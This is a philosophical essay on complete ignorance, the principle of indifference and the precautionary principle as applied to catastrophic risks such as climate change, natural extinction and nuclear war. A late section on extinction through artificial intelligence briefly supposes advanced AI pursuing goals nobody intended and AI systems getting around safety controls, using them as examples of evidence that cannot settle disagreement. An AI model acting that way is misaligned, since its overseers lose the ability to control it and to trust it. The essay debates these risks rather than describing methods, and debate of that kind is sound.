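If you are completely ignorant, you have the same degree of belief, I, in each of the three possibilities: catastrophe by war, catastrophe by disease, and no catastrophe. If war and disease are combined into "catastrophe", you are still ignorant, so "catastrophe" and "none" must also get equal degrees of belief. "None" means what it did before, so its degree is still I, and the degree for catastrophe must be I as well. You therefore believe in catastrophe exactly as much as you believe in catastrophe by war. These degrees of belief cannot be probabilities, because they would have to satisfy I + I = I. I would then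 be zero, and the probabilities of three possibilities that cover everything would add up to zero instead of one.

Norton reaches the same conclusion with a second argument, in which you expect a coded message and have two code books. Message 7 means "land" in the first book and "not land" in the second. If you are completely ignorant, learning that the sender is using the second book shouldn't change how strongly you believe the content of message 7. So you must believe "land" and "not land" to the same degree. Norton also assumes that a claim never gets a lower degree of belief than another claim that entails it, and shows that every claim that is neither certain nor impossible must then get the same degree.

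Norton's formal framework treats this as a set of ties, because he assumes that any two degrees of support can be compared. These ties make "catastrophe by war" exactly as likely as "catastrophe by war or disease". By de Finetti's additivity rule, we can remove war from both sides, which leaves disease no more likely than an impossible event. Norton therefore has to give up additivity to keep the ties.

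Eva objects that a person with these ties would make absurd choices. Suppose she can have a free bet that pays $1 million if the area of one of the factory's squares is between 1 and 2 square feet, or pay a penny for a bet that pays the same if the area is between 1 and 4. If she is equally confident of winning either bet, she won't pay the penny, even though the second bet wins whenever the first does and also wins if the area is between 2 and 4.

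Eva proposes instead that when you have no evidence about which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, you should not compare how likely they are. Dividing the possibilities differently doesn't lead this principle into contradiction, because the lack of a comparison, unlike equal likelihood, isn't transitive. For example, you can have no view on how the likelihood of 0–1 square feet compares with that of 1–2 or 1–4, and still think 1–4 more likely than 1–2.

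He also proves that if you have no evidence about any division of the possibilities, the only comparisons you can make are those that follow from logic. The proof needs the further rule that if A is at least as likely as B, then "not B" is at least as likely as "not A". Suppose you judged catastrophe by war at least as likely as catastrophe by disease. By the rule, "no catastrophe by disease" would be at least as likely as "no catastrophe by war". And "no catastrophe by war" is at least as likely as catastrophe by disease, since the two catastrophes exclude each other. So you would have judged catastrophe by disease no more likely than its absence, even though you have no evidence for comparing those two either.

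Read this way, the principle of indifference doesn't rule out complete ignorance. It requires complete ignorance of anyone who has no evidence.

Eva thinks such a person can still learn. Suppose an urn contains either only green marbles or a mixture in which one in ten is green, and you have no view about which. You draw a green marble. On his account, you should now think "all green" more likely if you already thought "all green, and I draw green" more likely than "mixed, and I draw green". Eva finds the earlier judgement compelling, but it doesn't follow from logic alone. Any probabilities that fit it must give "all green" more than 1/11 before the draw. Someone whose comparisons all came from logic would gain only further logical comparisons from the marble. So learning from evidence seems to require some comparisons that neither logic nor indifference can supply.

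### Suspending judgement

Many epistemologists think the right response to a complete lack of evidence is to suspend judgement. Filomeno, in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, illustrates their view with Indiana Jones, who knows only that one of ten chests contains treasure. On this view, he should say that he doesn't know which chest it is, and he shouldn't be 10 per cent confident of each, because that is already a judgement. Filomeno warns against treating suspended judgement as a judgement that the options are equally likely.

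Filomeno nevertheless thinks that if one path leads to two of the chests and another to the remaining eight, Jones should be more confident that the treasure is down the second path, even though he has no degree of belief about any chest. It follows from logic that adding a chest to a group can only make the group more likely to contain the treasure, but the two paths have no chests in common, so Filomeno needs a further argument. Believing that the treasure is down the first path would be a mistake in eight cases out of ten, compared with two for the second path. The worst result is the same either way, but lexicographic maximin breaks the tie in favour of the second path.

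This argument works only if we count the chests separately, and Filomeno limits it to cases where we know which possibilities are real. He accepts that suspending judgement is still the most cautious response, and the only proper one when we don't know the real possibilities. For a novel catastrophe, we rarely have possibilities we can count like the chests. Counting "war", "disease" and "none" would make catastrophe more likely than no catastrophe. Splitting "none" into an uneventful century, a narrow escape from war and a narrow escape from disease would make catastrophe less likely than no catastrophe. Even with chests, all ten could have some chance of holding the treasure while one of the two on the first path had a 99 per cent chance.

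### Does every rule for ignorance have this problem?

Gustafsson accepts that the Laplace rule depends on how we divide the states. In his example, one option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, their averages are 5 and 4, so the first option is better. If we split the second state into two states with the same outcomes, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option is better.

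He replies that this objection would also count against every plausible alternative. Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions contradict one another once we also require people to prefer an option that is at least as good in every state and better in one. Gustafsson proves much the same result, and thinks we should give up the condition that splitting a state into duplicates makes no difference. Lexicographic maximin violates that condition, as the Laplace rule does, while maximin and Hurwicz's rule satisfy it only by violating the added requirement.

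Gustafsson's result is a good answer to someone who rejects the Laplace rule as arbitrary and uses lexicographic maximin instead. He admits that it doesn't tell us which division is right. It also doesn't apply to someone with gaps in her preferences. One of his conditions is that two options are equally good if they differ only in swapping the outcomes of two states, neither of which is more probable than the other. He notes that we could weaken this to say only that neither option is better, but we would then have to assume separately that people can rank everything. Without that assumption, someone with gaps in her preferences can satisfy all the conditions by preferring an option only when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, but she will then seldom have a preference.

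Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, takes such difficulties as a sign that real decision-makers can always assign probabilities, "even vague or indeterminate ones". In his example, you find a discarded plastic bag in a park, and a friend offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials in green ink, in which case you must pay a penny. Under maximin, you should refuse. Schwarz thinks that all rules for choosing without probabilities are terrible, and that this helps to explain why any minimally rational person can always assign probabilities.

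But you know what people usually leave in plastic bags, so the example hardly shows how to choose without any evidence. As with the betting argument, we may need probabilities without having them. Schwarz also weakens his claim considerably by allowing vague probabilities. If "vague" includes the set of all probability functions, somebody can assign probabilities in his sense and still be completely ignorant.

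Schwarz also tests Gustafsson's suggestion for choosing the division, which is to separate two states whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them. Suppose you have seen a thousand ravens, all black, and can bet on whether the next one will be black. It could be many other colours, and some possible bet would distinguish each of them, so each counts as a separate state. If you treated all these states as equally probable, you would bet that the next raven won't be black. Schwarz thinks the Laplace rule would do better if it used White's test and gave two states equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. But he adds that this would no longer be a rule for choosing under ignorance, because anyone following it must first adopt degrees of belief.

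The same is true of indifference in general. An official who judges a catastrophe as likely as not because she has no evidence is no longer completely ignorant by Stefánsson's definition, since she has made a comparison. But she knows no more than a colleague who suspends judgement, and her evidence justifies her comparison no better than it would justify one by him.

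## Does background knowledge always supply a comparison?

An official who has to decide about a catastrophic risk usually knows something about it. Even without a reliable model, she may have some data, a general theory, an idea of how the catastrophe would happen, or expert opinions. If any of this supports a comparison, she isn't completely ignorant and doesn't need the principle of indifference. This is one of the two strongest arguments for Stefánsson's view that complete ignorance is rare. The other is that people can't take sensible precautions without first separating serious dangers from far-fetched ones, which seems to involve comparing them.

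### Comparing without a reliable model

Governments usually invoke the precautionary principle when there is scientific uncertainty about a danger. Aven (2011), in *On Different Types of Uncertainties in the Context of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle needs a stronger condition than uncertainty about the danger. As Stefánsson explains, Aven's definition covers both uncertainty about what figures to put into a model and the more severe lack of any accurate model.

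Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, can involve both uncertainty about a model's inputs and the lack of an accurate model. Stefánsson supposes that scientists have an accurate model of its effect on the climate but are unsure of some of the inputs. They have no accurate model of its overall effects, because nobody can list everything that such a novel intervention might do.

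Even a model with uncertain inputs can support a comparison. Suppose that the planet would warm by between 2 and 5 degrees without geoengineering, and that geoengineering would reduce this by between 0.2 and 1 degree. We don't know the right figures, or how much warming would be catastrophic, but geoengineering reduces warming whichever figures we use. So it can't make a warming catastrophe more likely, and it makes one less likely if there is any chance that the reduction would prevent it.

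Cox (2011), in *Clarifying Types of Uncertainty*, objects that it is hard to say when a model is accurate or when the uncertainty about its inputs is small. Even a correct model with fairly certain inputs may predict badly, and making the inputs less certain can sometimes make the output *more* certain. This makes Aven's distinction between milder and more severe uncertainty less clear, but the comparison doesn't depend on where that line is drawn, because it requires only that every plausible set of inputs leads to the same ranking.

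The decision also depends on whether the reduced danger from warming outweighs the increased danger of unforeseen harm. Stefánsson's decision-maker may judge that it does, but he describes only her judgement about warming as justified. She can learn nothing from the climate model about harms it leaves out, so she has to rely on her general sense of how large-scale interventions in nature turn out. The case is therefore good evidence for the minimal claim but much weaker evidence for the decision-relevant one.

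When scientists have several imperfect models, they can look for conclusions on which the models agree. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, gives an example from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its models produced quite different probabilities for how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled, but in all of them warming of less than 1.5°C was very unlikely. Sprenger thinks such agreement should increase our confidence if the models differ in structure, because their individual errors can cancel out. He is more doubtful about getting meaningful probabilities for extreme events such as runaway warming. That is a problem for the argument from evidence, since the comparisons we most need are about extreme events.

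Vaguer evidence can count too. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser's list of the evidence policy-makers have besides published probabilities. It includes background knowledge of how stable natural systems are under human influence, science's record in forecasting long-term trends, and even the tone of voice in which scientists talk about climate change. Hopster admits that some of this evidence is very weak.

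### How much a bound can settle

Wagner and Weitzman's claim that a climate catastrophe has at least a 10 per cent chance of happening implies many comparisons, such as that a catastrophe is more likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 20, 100 or a million. Whether such a bound helps with a decision depends on how the cost of acting compares with the damage a catastrophe would do. Suppose that a policy would certainly prevent the catastrophe. If we care only about expected losses, the policy is worth adopting when the probability of catastrophe is higher than the policy's cost as a share of the damage. The bound is enough to justify a policy that costs 5 per cent of the damage, but not one that costs 15 per cent.

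Adding an upper bound may not settle the matter either. If the probability lies between 10 and 20 per cent, Stefánsson suggests we might use maxmin expected utility, a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected utility across that range. Doing nothing has its lowest expected utility at 20 per cent, when the expected loss is 20 per cent of the damage. The second policy costs 15 per cent whatever the probability, so under this rule we should adopt it. Stefánsson thinks the rule is arguably too cautious, and mentions a version that also gives some weight to each option's highest expected utility. If we gave the highest more weight than the lowest, we would do nothing.

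Even without precise probabilities, we can also tell which of two catastrophes is more likely if the lower bound for one is above the upper bound for the other. Researchers have put an upper bound on the probability of human extinction from natural causes, even though it has never happened.

### The evidence from human survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, point out that nobody can observe how often humans go extinct, and that any list of natural dangers might leave some out. They therefore reasoned from humanity's survival so far, which is evidence about all natural dangers together, including any that nobody has identified.

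Suppose that natural causes threaten to wipe out humanity at a constant yearly rate μ, which fits the fossil record of many other groups of species reasonably well. The probability of surviving for at least t years is then

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. If it had been 1 in 87,000, the probability would have been about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Even a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about 0.7 per cent over a century. So if Wagner and Weitzman are right, a climate catastrophe is more likely than natural extinction within the next hundred years.

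This reasoning still relies on a starting comparison between the rates. The figures of one in a million and one in ten tell us how probable our survival would be at each rate, not how probable each rate is. Suppose someone started out thinking that a rate of 1 in 14,000 was a million times more probable than a negligible one. After learning how long humans have survived, she should think the two about equally probable. To get the bound, we have to assume that such a lopsided starting opinion is unreasonable. That assumption is very modest, but someone completely ignorant about the rate can't make it, for the same reason she couldn't learn anything from Eva's green marble.

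Survivor bias is also a worry. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long record of survival, even if the risk is high and their ancestors were lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of such research. In their simplest model, a species has the same chance of doing so each year, and the bias is small. However low that chance is, the bound of 1 in 14,000 rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 by a factor of less than 2. The bias is small because a species that develops science despite a high risk of extinction will usually have done so faster than average. Suppose extinction typically takes a thousand years and science a million. A species that develops science first will typically have done so within about a thousand years, so its scientists would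 find a short record, rather than one of 200,000 years.

The bias is serious only if science almost never develops early. If it always took exactly 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of our record would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because nearly all biological and cultural processes involve some chance. Evidence also suggests that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

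They also compared the bounds with evidence that is less open to this bias. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for a typical mammal species is a yearly extinction risk of 1.8 in a million. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. All of these figures imply a yearly risk well below 1 in 87,000.

The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If we apply the same formula to those years and assume the risk has been constant, we can conclude only that the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons is almost certainly below 1 in 6 and probably below 1 in 35. These are still comparisons, so they support the minimal claim, but they would rarely help anyone make a decision. A technology introduced this year has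 no record, so the formula can't rule out any level of risk from it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest bound on natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is only a supposition, and they admit that estimates of human-made risks rely far more on speculation. This looks like what Ellsberg called considerable ignorance, in which people can make a comparison but have little reason to trust it.

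Thinking about how extinction would happen helps only a little in comparing risks. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People's attempts to respond would also have to fail. Extinction is therefore less likely than a disaster that meets at least some of these conditions, but this mostly follows from logic, since any disaster that meets them all also meets some. To say whether a nuclear war or an engineered disease is more likely to meet them all, we would need to know how hard each condition is to meet in each case.

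### Which cases should we count?

When we estimate a probability from past cases, we have to decide which cases to count, and different choices can lead to different answers. This is called the reference-class problem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, for example, could start the human record at several points:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk is probably below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
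|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The first members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bounds differ by a factor of ten depending on where we start the record, but this matters little here. Under every bound, natural extinction in a given year is almost certainly less likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 14,000.

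In other cases, the choice of reference class can reverse a comparison. Suppose a regulator wants to get rid of a pest in a lake. She can use a familiar poison, which has caused ecological collapse in 1 lake in 1,000, or release a gene-edited fish that eats the pest. Gene-edited fish have caused a collapse in 1 lake in 10,000, but all those lakes already had the unedited species. Fish species that were new to a lake have caused a collapse in 1 lake in 50. Her fish is both edited and new to the lake, and nobody has released such a fish before. It seems safer than the poison if she counts it as an edited fish, and more dangerous if she counts it as a new species.

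She is better off than someone facing the partition problem, because she has data about both classes. If she is confident that one of the two figures is roughly right, she can say that a collapse is less likely than not, so she isn't completely ignorant. But she can't say which option is more likely to cause one, which is what she needs to know.

### How much weight such judgements deserve

Stefánsson answers critics who would give such comparisons little weight by arguing that the comparisons should still count, though less than well-tested probabilities. He says most people would agree that we should maximise some kind of expected value when we have well-tested probabilities. Defenders of the precautionary principle reject maximising expected value when the science is uncertain and the outcome could be catastrophic. Stefánsson suggests that they are declining to give the likelihood judgements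 full weight, and thinks we should arguably combine such judgements with a more cautious rule.

It makes sense to give such judgements some weight if they are at least better than nothing, but they can also mislead. Sprenger describes how scientists tried to save the Sumatran rhino in the 1980s. They asked experts for the probabilities of hazards such as poaching and habitat loss, and used the answers to compare options such as moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. Captive breeding came out best, and policy-makers adopted it, with disastrous results. Captive breeding is especially vulnerable to accidents in the captive population, so it can look much better than it is if experts underestimate how likely such accidents are.

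The scientists had made exactly the comparison that their decision required, which shows that people can make such a comparison by judgement without having evidence good enough to rely on. This one failure doesn't show that experts' comparisons are usually worthless. Other researchers reanalysed the problem in 2005 and looked for the option that would still meet a minimum standard even if the original estimates were far off. This is one way to give experts' judgements some weight but not full weight.

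It isn't always clear how to use background knowledge to compare risks. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson (2014) imagine that you know for certain that one activity has a 30 per cent chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and have a weakly justified belief that another has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. It may not be obvious which activity you have better grounds to restrict. If you think the second is more dangerous, you have compared them, but you could reasonably hesitate to act on that comparison.

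### Ruling out far-fetched catastrophes

The other argument starts from the observation that we can imagine almost anything causing a disaster. Carter and Peterson note that if the mere possibility of damage justified precautions, we would face far too many restrictions. Most writers on the precautionary principle therefore combine it with the *de minimis* principle, under which we should ignore sufficiently improbable risks. The name comes from a legal maxim that courts shouldn't concern themselves with trifles. In the 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration applied the idea to substances that could in principle cause cancer but were very unlikely to do so in the quantities people used. Carter and Peterson give the example of food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion.

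If mere possibilities count, imagined disasters count for and against every option. Some people fear that 5G phone networks will do enormous damage to health, but we can just as easily imagine that a ban on 5G would delay a crucial warning, causing millions of deaths.

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) draws a parallel with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should practise religion to avoid any chance of eternal damnation. A familiar objection is that religions make incompatible demands, so the wager doesn't support following any particular one. Munthe argues that the same objection applies to existential risks, by which he means vague possibilities of an ultimate harm such as the end of humanity. Nature or human action might cause such a harm in so many ways that the mere possibility of one gives little support to any specific action.

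Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes. If every imaginable disaster counts, every option has the same worst outcome, so maximin treats all the options as equally good. So even someone who wants a rule for complete ignorance must first decide which disasters to include.

Defenders of precaution generally accept that they must exclude some threats. Gardiner requires outcomes to be "realistic", and Steel grades them from strongly supported by evidence to merely possible. Hopster, drawing on Roser, argues that such a requirement makes no sense if people have no probabilities at all. To recognise a danger as realistic, they need some evidence for it, which they could in principle express as a probability, even if a very imprecise one. He therefore thinks Gardiner's principle should apply when probabilities are unclear, not when they are absent.

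If the threshold is a number, such as one in a billion, applying it amounts to comparing the danger with a draw from an urn. Carter and Peterson point out that experts only have to judge whether the probability is below the threshold, and don't need to know its exact value.

Anyone who dismisses some catastrophes as too unlikely and takes others seriously has compared their likelihoods. This supports the minimal claim. It is also a problem for people who want to avoid Stefánsson's theorems by using the precautionary principle only under complete ignorance. The principle gives them no guidance unless they can tell realistic dangers from far-fetched ones, and if they can do that by likelihood, they aren't completely ignorant.

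### What a threshold leaves open

If we know only which catastrophes have a probability above some threshold, we know that each of them is more likely than any catastrophe below it, but not which of them is most likely. For example, if two catastrophes are both above one in a million, one could have a probability of one in a thousand and the other one in three, or the other way round.

The argument therefore supports a comparison between options only in some cases. If one option carries a realistic risk of catastrophe and the other only a far-fetched one, we know which is more likely to end in catastrophe. But when both carry a realistic risk, as solar geoengineering and unchecked warming do, the threshold between realistic and far-fetched risks doesn't help us choose between them.

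Steel's grades can help more, since we can rank a catastrophe with strong evidence above one with minimal evidence. But we can't use them to rank two catastrophes in the same grade. We also can't assume the two are tied, because one might become slightly more likely and stay in the same grade. No reasonable number of grades would establish the completeness claim.

With some thresholds, a danger that passes isn't even always more likely than one that fails. Many people think that we need less evidence to take precautions against a worse catastrophe. They might take human extinction seriously at a probability of one in 100,000 and dismiss a minor flood at one in 1,000. Extinction would then pass the threshold and the flood would fail, although the flood is more likely. Hopster accepts that standards should vary in this way, but only for threats that first meet a fixed minimum standard. We could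 rank dangers by whether they meet that minimum, but not by whether they also meet the varying standard.

Thresholds may also measure the quality of evidence instead of likelihood. Carter and Peterson imagine that you estimate the chance of getting cancer from a substance at one in a billion, but think there is only a 1 per cent chance that your estimate is right. Multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion. The less you trust your estimate, the safer the substance appears, which they say is clearly the wrong conclusion.

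Hopster defends multiplication for cases in which we have already identified the worst realistic outcome and are asking whether the evidence for it is good enough. He argues that the weaker this evidence is, the less seriously we should take the outcome. Carter and Peterson seem to have a different kind of evidence in mind. Hopster is considering evidence of danger, whereas your estimate of one in a billion is evidence that the substance is safe, so doubting it should make you more worried.

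In either case, multiplication leaves out what is likely if the evidence is wrong. The full probability of cancer in Carter and Peterson's example is

0.01 × (1 in a billion) + 0.99 × q,

where q is the probability of cancer if your estimate is wrong. If q is one in a thousand, the total is almost one in a thousand. But if you have no idea what q is, you can't tell whether the risk is small enough to ignore.

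A regulator may still have to treat the substance as safe or unsafe, and she may decide on practical grounds. According to Munthe, how much time and money we should spend investigating possible threats seems to be the only basis for deciding how good the evidence must be. If a regulator dismisses an untested danger because she lacks the time or money to investigate it, she hasn't judged it less likely than the dangers she takes seriously.

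## Which catastrophic risks are the best candidates for complete ignorance?

An official who has no data about a danger, and can't get any, may still be able to say whether it is more or less likely than another danger. In a 1921 book on probability, Keynes argued that we can't rank every pair of probabilities, and that this needn't be a failure of reasoning. Most of his examples are only about particular pairs, so they may offer only limited support for the view that complete ignorance is common.

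### Keynes on what we cannot compare

Suppose scientists run three sets of experiments, each meant to support a different general law. The first set contains the most experiments, the second varies the irrelevant conditions most carefully, and the third supports a law with a wider scope. Keynes thought the question of which law is most probable has no answer, because we can't weigh the number of experiments against their variety or the law's scope. But if we add a favourable fact to the evidence for a single law, we can say that it has become more probable.

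Keynes compared probability to similarity. A book bound in blue morocco leather and a book bound in red calf are both more like one bound in red morocco than a book in blue calf is, but we may be unable to say which of the two is closer. He therefore pictured probabilities as points on many paths from impossibility to certainty, and thought we can compare two of them only if they lie on the same path. Broad (1922) explained in a review of Keynes's book that where two paths cross, we may be able to compare probabilities on different paths indirectly, by comparing each with the probability at the crossing.

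Ramsey (1922) objected that two probabilities may be comparable even if our logical insight is too limited for us to compare them. He may be right, but that doesn't help an official who can't tell how two dangers compare.

If Keynes is right, the completeness claim is false, but the minimal claim can still be true. He gives several examples of comparisons without numbers. In one, a beauty contest finalist missed her appointment with the contest's judge, who was to choose 12 winners from 50 finalists, and she sued for the value of her lost chance. She had come top in her district, so her chance was better than that of a finalist who hadn't, but nobody could say how much better.

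He was more sceptical about the figures that insurers quote. In August 1912, underwriters at Lloyd's charged 60 per cent of the sum insured for a policy that paid out if Woodrow Wilson became US president, 30 per cent for one on William Howard Taft and 20 per cent for one on Theodore Roosevelt. A broker who sold equal amounts of all three would collect 110 per cent and pay out at most 100, so he could profit without any opinion about who was likely to win. To sell only the Wilson policy, he would need to think Wilson's chance was below 60 per cent.

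Keynes also thought that anyone who claims two probabilities can be ordered must show this in each case rather than presume it. In a 2019 footnote, Stefánsson asks us to presume the weaker claim that people can nearly always compare at least something.

Keynes's best-known remark on the subject is "We simply do not know." It comes from *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article answering critics of his book of almost the same name, although some writers date the remark to 1921. He was writing about such things as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and how soon a new invention would become obsolete. He says there is no scientific basis for forming any "calculable" probability about them.

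Someone can accept this and still judge some outcomes more likely than others. Copper was surely more likely to cost less than ten times as much in 1957 than to cost a thousand times as much. The passage is therefore evidence of Knightian uncertainty, but not of complete ignorance.

The same article gives a reason to distrust some of the comparisons people do make. Keynes argues that when people have to act without knowing, they assume that the future will be like the present, that current prices reflect a correct view of what is coming, and that other people may be better informed. If everyone copies everyone else, the result is a conventional judgement, which can change suddenly because so little supports it. A whole profession could therefore agree that one danger is greater than another without having better evidence than any single member had alone.

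### Deep uncertainty

In 2010 the policy analysts Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau defined deep uncertainty partly as being unable or unwilling to rank possible outcomes by likelihood. This is very close to Stefánsson's definition of complete ignorance, and it shows that people who advise governments think the condition is real.

Others use "deep uncertainty" for something weaker. In Farber's *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022), uncertainty is deep when nobody can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. His main example is climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the term for the collapse of ice sheets in West Antarctica, and for the rise in sea level, if the planet warms by more than 3°C. But the panel also says that warming above its "very likely" range is extremely unlikely, so it does compare the likelihoods of different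 amounts of warming.

The US government's 2003 guidance on regulation, which Farber thinks badly needs updating, also calls for agencies to compare the likelihood of scenarios when they can't quantify it. It suggests that they present a range of plausible scenarios, with any information that might help show which is most likely.

Having a term for a condition isn't evidence that the condition is common. Analysts may also decline to rank scenarios by likelihood because they want a plan that would work tolerably well in all of them. They would then count as completely ignorant even if they could rank the scenarios when asked. To find out whether people are unable to compare likelihoods, we have to look at particular dangers.

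### Extinction through artificial intelligence

Stefánsson's candidate is human extinction through artificial intelligence. Experts are willing to guess at its likelihood, so it doesn't fit the definition in his 2019 footnote. But in his 2020 overview, he asks whether we *know* how the likelihoods compare, and experts' willingness to guess doesn't show that we do.

Guesses would still be useful if evidence gradually corrected them. The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that evidence doesn't correct guesses about AI in this way. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks lead to about the same figure, given the available evidence. The probability that an asteroid will wipe us out is canonical, because astronomers keep measuring orbits and their measurements would bring any reasonable estimates together.

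With AI, the essay argues, the evidence so far fits opposite theories equally well. By Bayes's rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one theory divided by how probable it is under the other. Suppose one researcher thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that advanced AI will pursue goals nobody intended, and a colleague thinks they are 1 to 9. Both theories predict that nothing terrible will happen this year, because AI isn't advanced enough yet. If nothing terrible does happen, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the researchers' odds stay where they were.

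Other evidence could make two researchers disagree more about the risk from AI. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one may conclude that AI is getting harder to control, while the other may conclude that the scare will prompt governments to regulate AI in time.

As with natural extinction, our survival so far counts against any theory on which AI would probably have killed us already, but not against one on which the danger begins only with some future system.

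Stefánsson suggests that people who are merely aware of a danger might postpone the decision until they have more information, or keep their options open. If the essay is right about the evidence, waiting would be much less useful than it seems, because the information that arrives before a catastrophe may not resolve the uncertainty.

The ideal reasoners in the essay give simpler theories higher starting probabilities. Which theories are simple depends on the concepts used to state them, just as the length of a computer program depends on the programming language. But translating from one language to another adds only a fixed amount to the length. This limits how far apart the reasoners' estimates can be, so the essay doesn't conclude that any figure is as good as any other.

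That limit depends on treating simplicity as a guide to truth. The economist Charles Manski writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that he knows of no serious foundation for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. His criticism applies here too, although he isn't writing about extinction. If he is right, the reasoners' estimates could differ by more than the essay allows.

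Manski thinks researchers should instead report whatever follows from the data and credible assumptions, which is often only a range. Suppose a regulator asks every AI company whether one of its systems has ever got around a safety control. Half of them answer, and a tenth of those say yes. If she assumes nothing about the rest, the true share of companies with such a system could be anything from 5 to 55 per cent. Having more companies to ask wouldn't narrow the range if half of them still didn't answer.

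We can treat the two researchers in the same way. Suppose they agree that the probability of extinction this century is 60 per cent if AI will pursue unintended goals and 1 per cent if it won't. The first researcher's overall probability is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.01,

or about 48 per cent. Her colleague's is about 7 per cent. If we regard both starting points as reasonable, and no others, we can say that extinction is less likely than not, and more likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 20. We could also say that it is more likely than natural extinction, which has a probability of at most about 0.7 per cent over a century.

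We can no longer make any of these three comparisons if we include both someone who is nearly certain of extinction and someone who thinks it practically impossible, because the range of probabilities then runs from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. Whether we are completely ignorant therefore depends on which views count as reasonable, and the people who disagree about AI also disagree about that.

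Some comparisons would still hold even then. For example, AI is less likely to cause our extinction in the next minute than a coin is to land heads, and this doesn't follow from logic alone. So the minimal claim holds, but only because of a comparison with no practical use. The decision-relevant claim is much harder to defend. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know how this would change the risk over several decades, and the two researchers may not even agree on whether a slowdown would raise or lower it. If their disagreement is reasonable, this case is a counterexample to both the decision-relevant claim and the completeness claim, at least if comparisons have to be justified.

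### When a precaution creates another danger

Even when both dangers are well understood, a decision-maker may also be unable to make the comparison a decision depends on. Suppose a government is considering a laboratory that would study dangerous viruses. Its research might prevent a catastrophic pandemic, but a virus might also escape and cause one. The government can therefore judge that the laboratory would make a natural pandemic less likely and an escape more likely, and neither judgment follows from logic alone. But these judgments don't settle whether the laboratory would make a catastrophe of either kind more or less likely overall, which is what the government needs to know.

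We can reduce this to a single comparison. There are four possibilities: a catastrophe happens only if the government builds the laboratory, only if it doesn't, in both cases, or in neither. The last two make no difference to the choice. By additivity, the laboratory makes a catastrophe less likely exactly when

P(it prevents one) > P(it causes one).

Suppose the probability on the left is between 0.1 and 2 per cent, and the one on the right is between 0.05 and 3 per cent. The ranges overlap, as they did for the two flood barriers, so the government can't tell whether the laboratory would raise or lower the overall risk.

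This is the difficulty with Keynes's three experiments, where considerations of different kinds point in different directions. The same is true of solar geoengineering. Manski gives an everyday example in which a doctor can either monitor a patient who may become ill or treat her aggressively straight away. Treatment makes the illness less likely or less severe but may have side effects. Manski argues that the doctor needs to know the relative size of these effects, not just recognise both.

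The best reply is that people can often find something to compare both dangers with. This is like Broad's suggestion about paths that cross. Suppose the government moves the laboratory to a remote island, and engineers show that the laboratory is now less likely to cause a catastrophe than a person is to draw the one marked ball from an urn of 1,000. The laboratory is at least as likely to prevent a catastrophe as the person is to draw that ball. The government can then say that the laboratory would reduce the overall risk, although it still has no exact figure for either danger.

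This works only if the two ranges can be separated. If they can't, the decision-relevant claim fails for this choice, even though nobody is completely ignorant of either danger. Cases like this are probably much more common than complete ignorance, because they require only two imprecise estimates.

### Something nobody has thought of

A person who suspects that her list of dangers is incomplete can add "something else" at the end, which philosophers call a catch-all. She may not be able to compare it with anything, because she doesn't know what it contains. The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought nobody could know what probability to give it, and proposed a measure of uncertainty that doesn't use probabilities.

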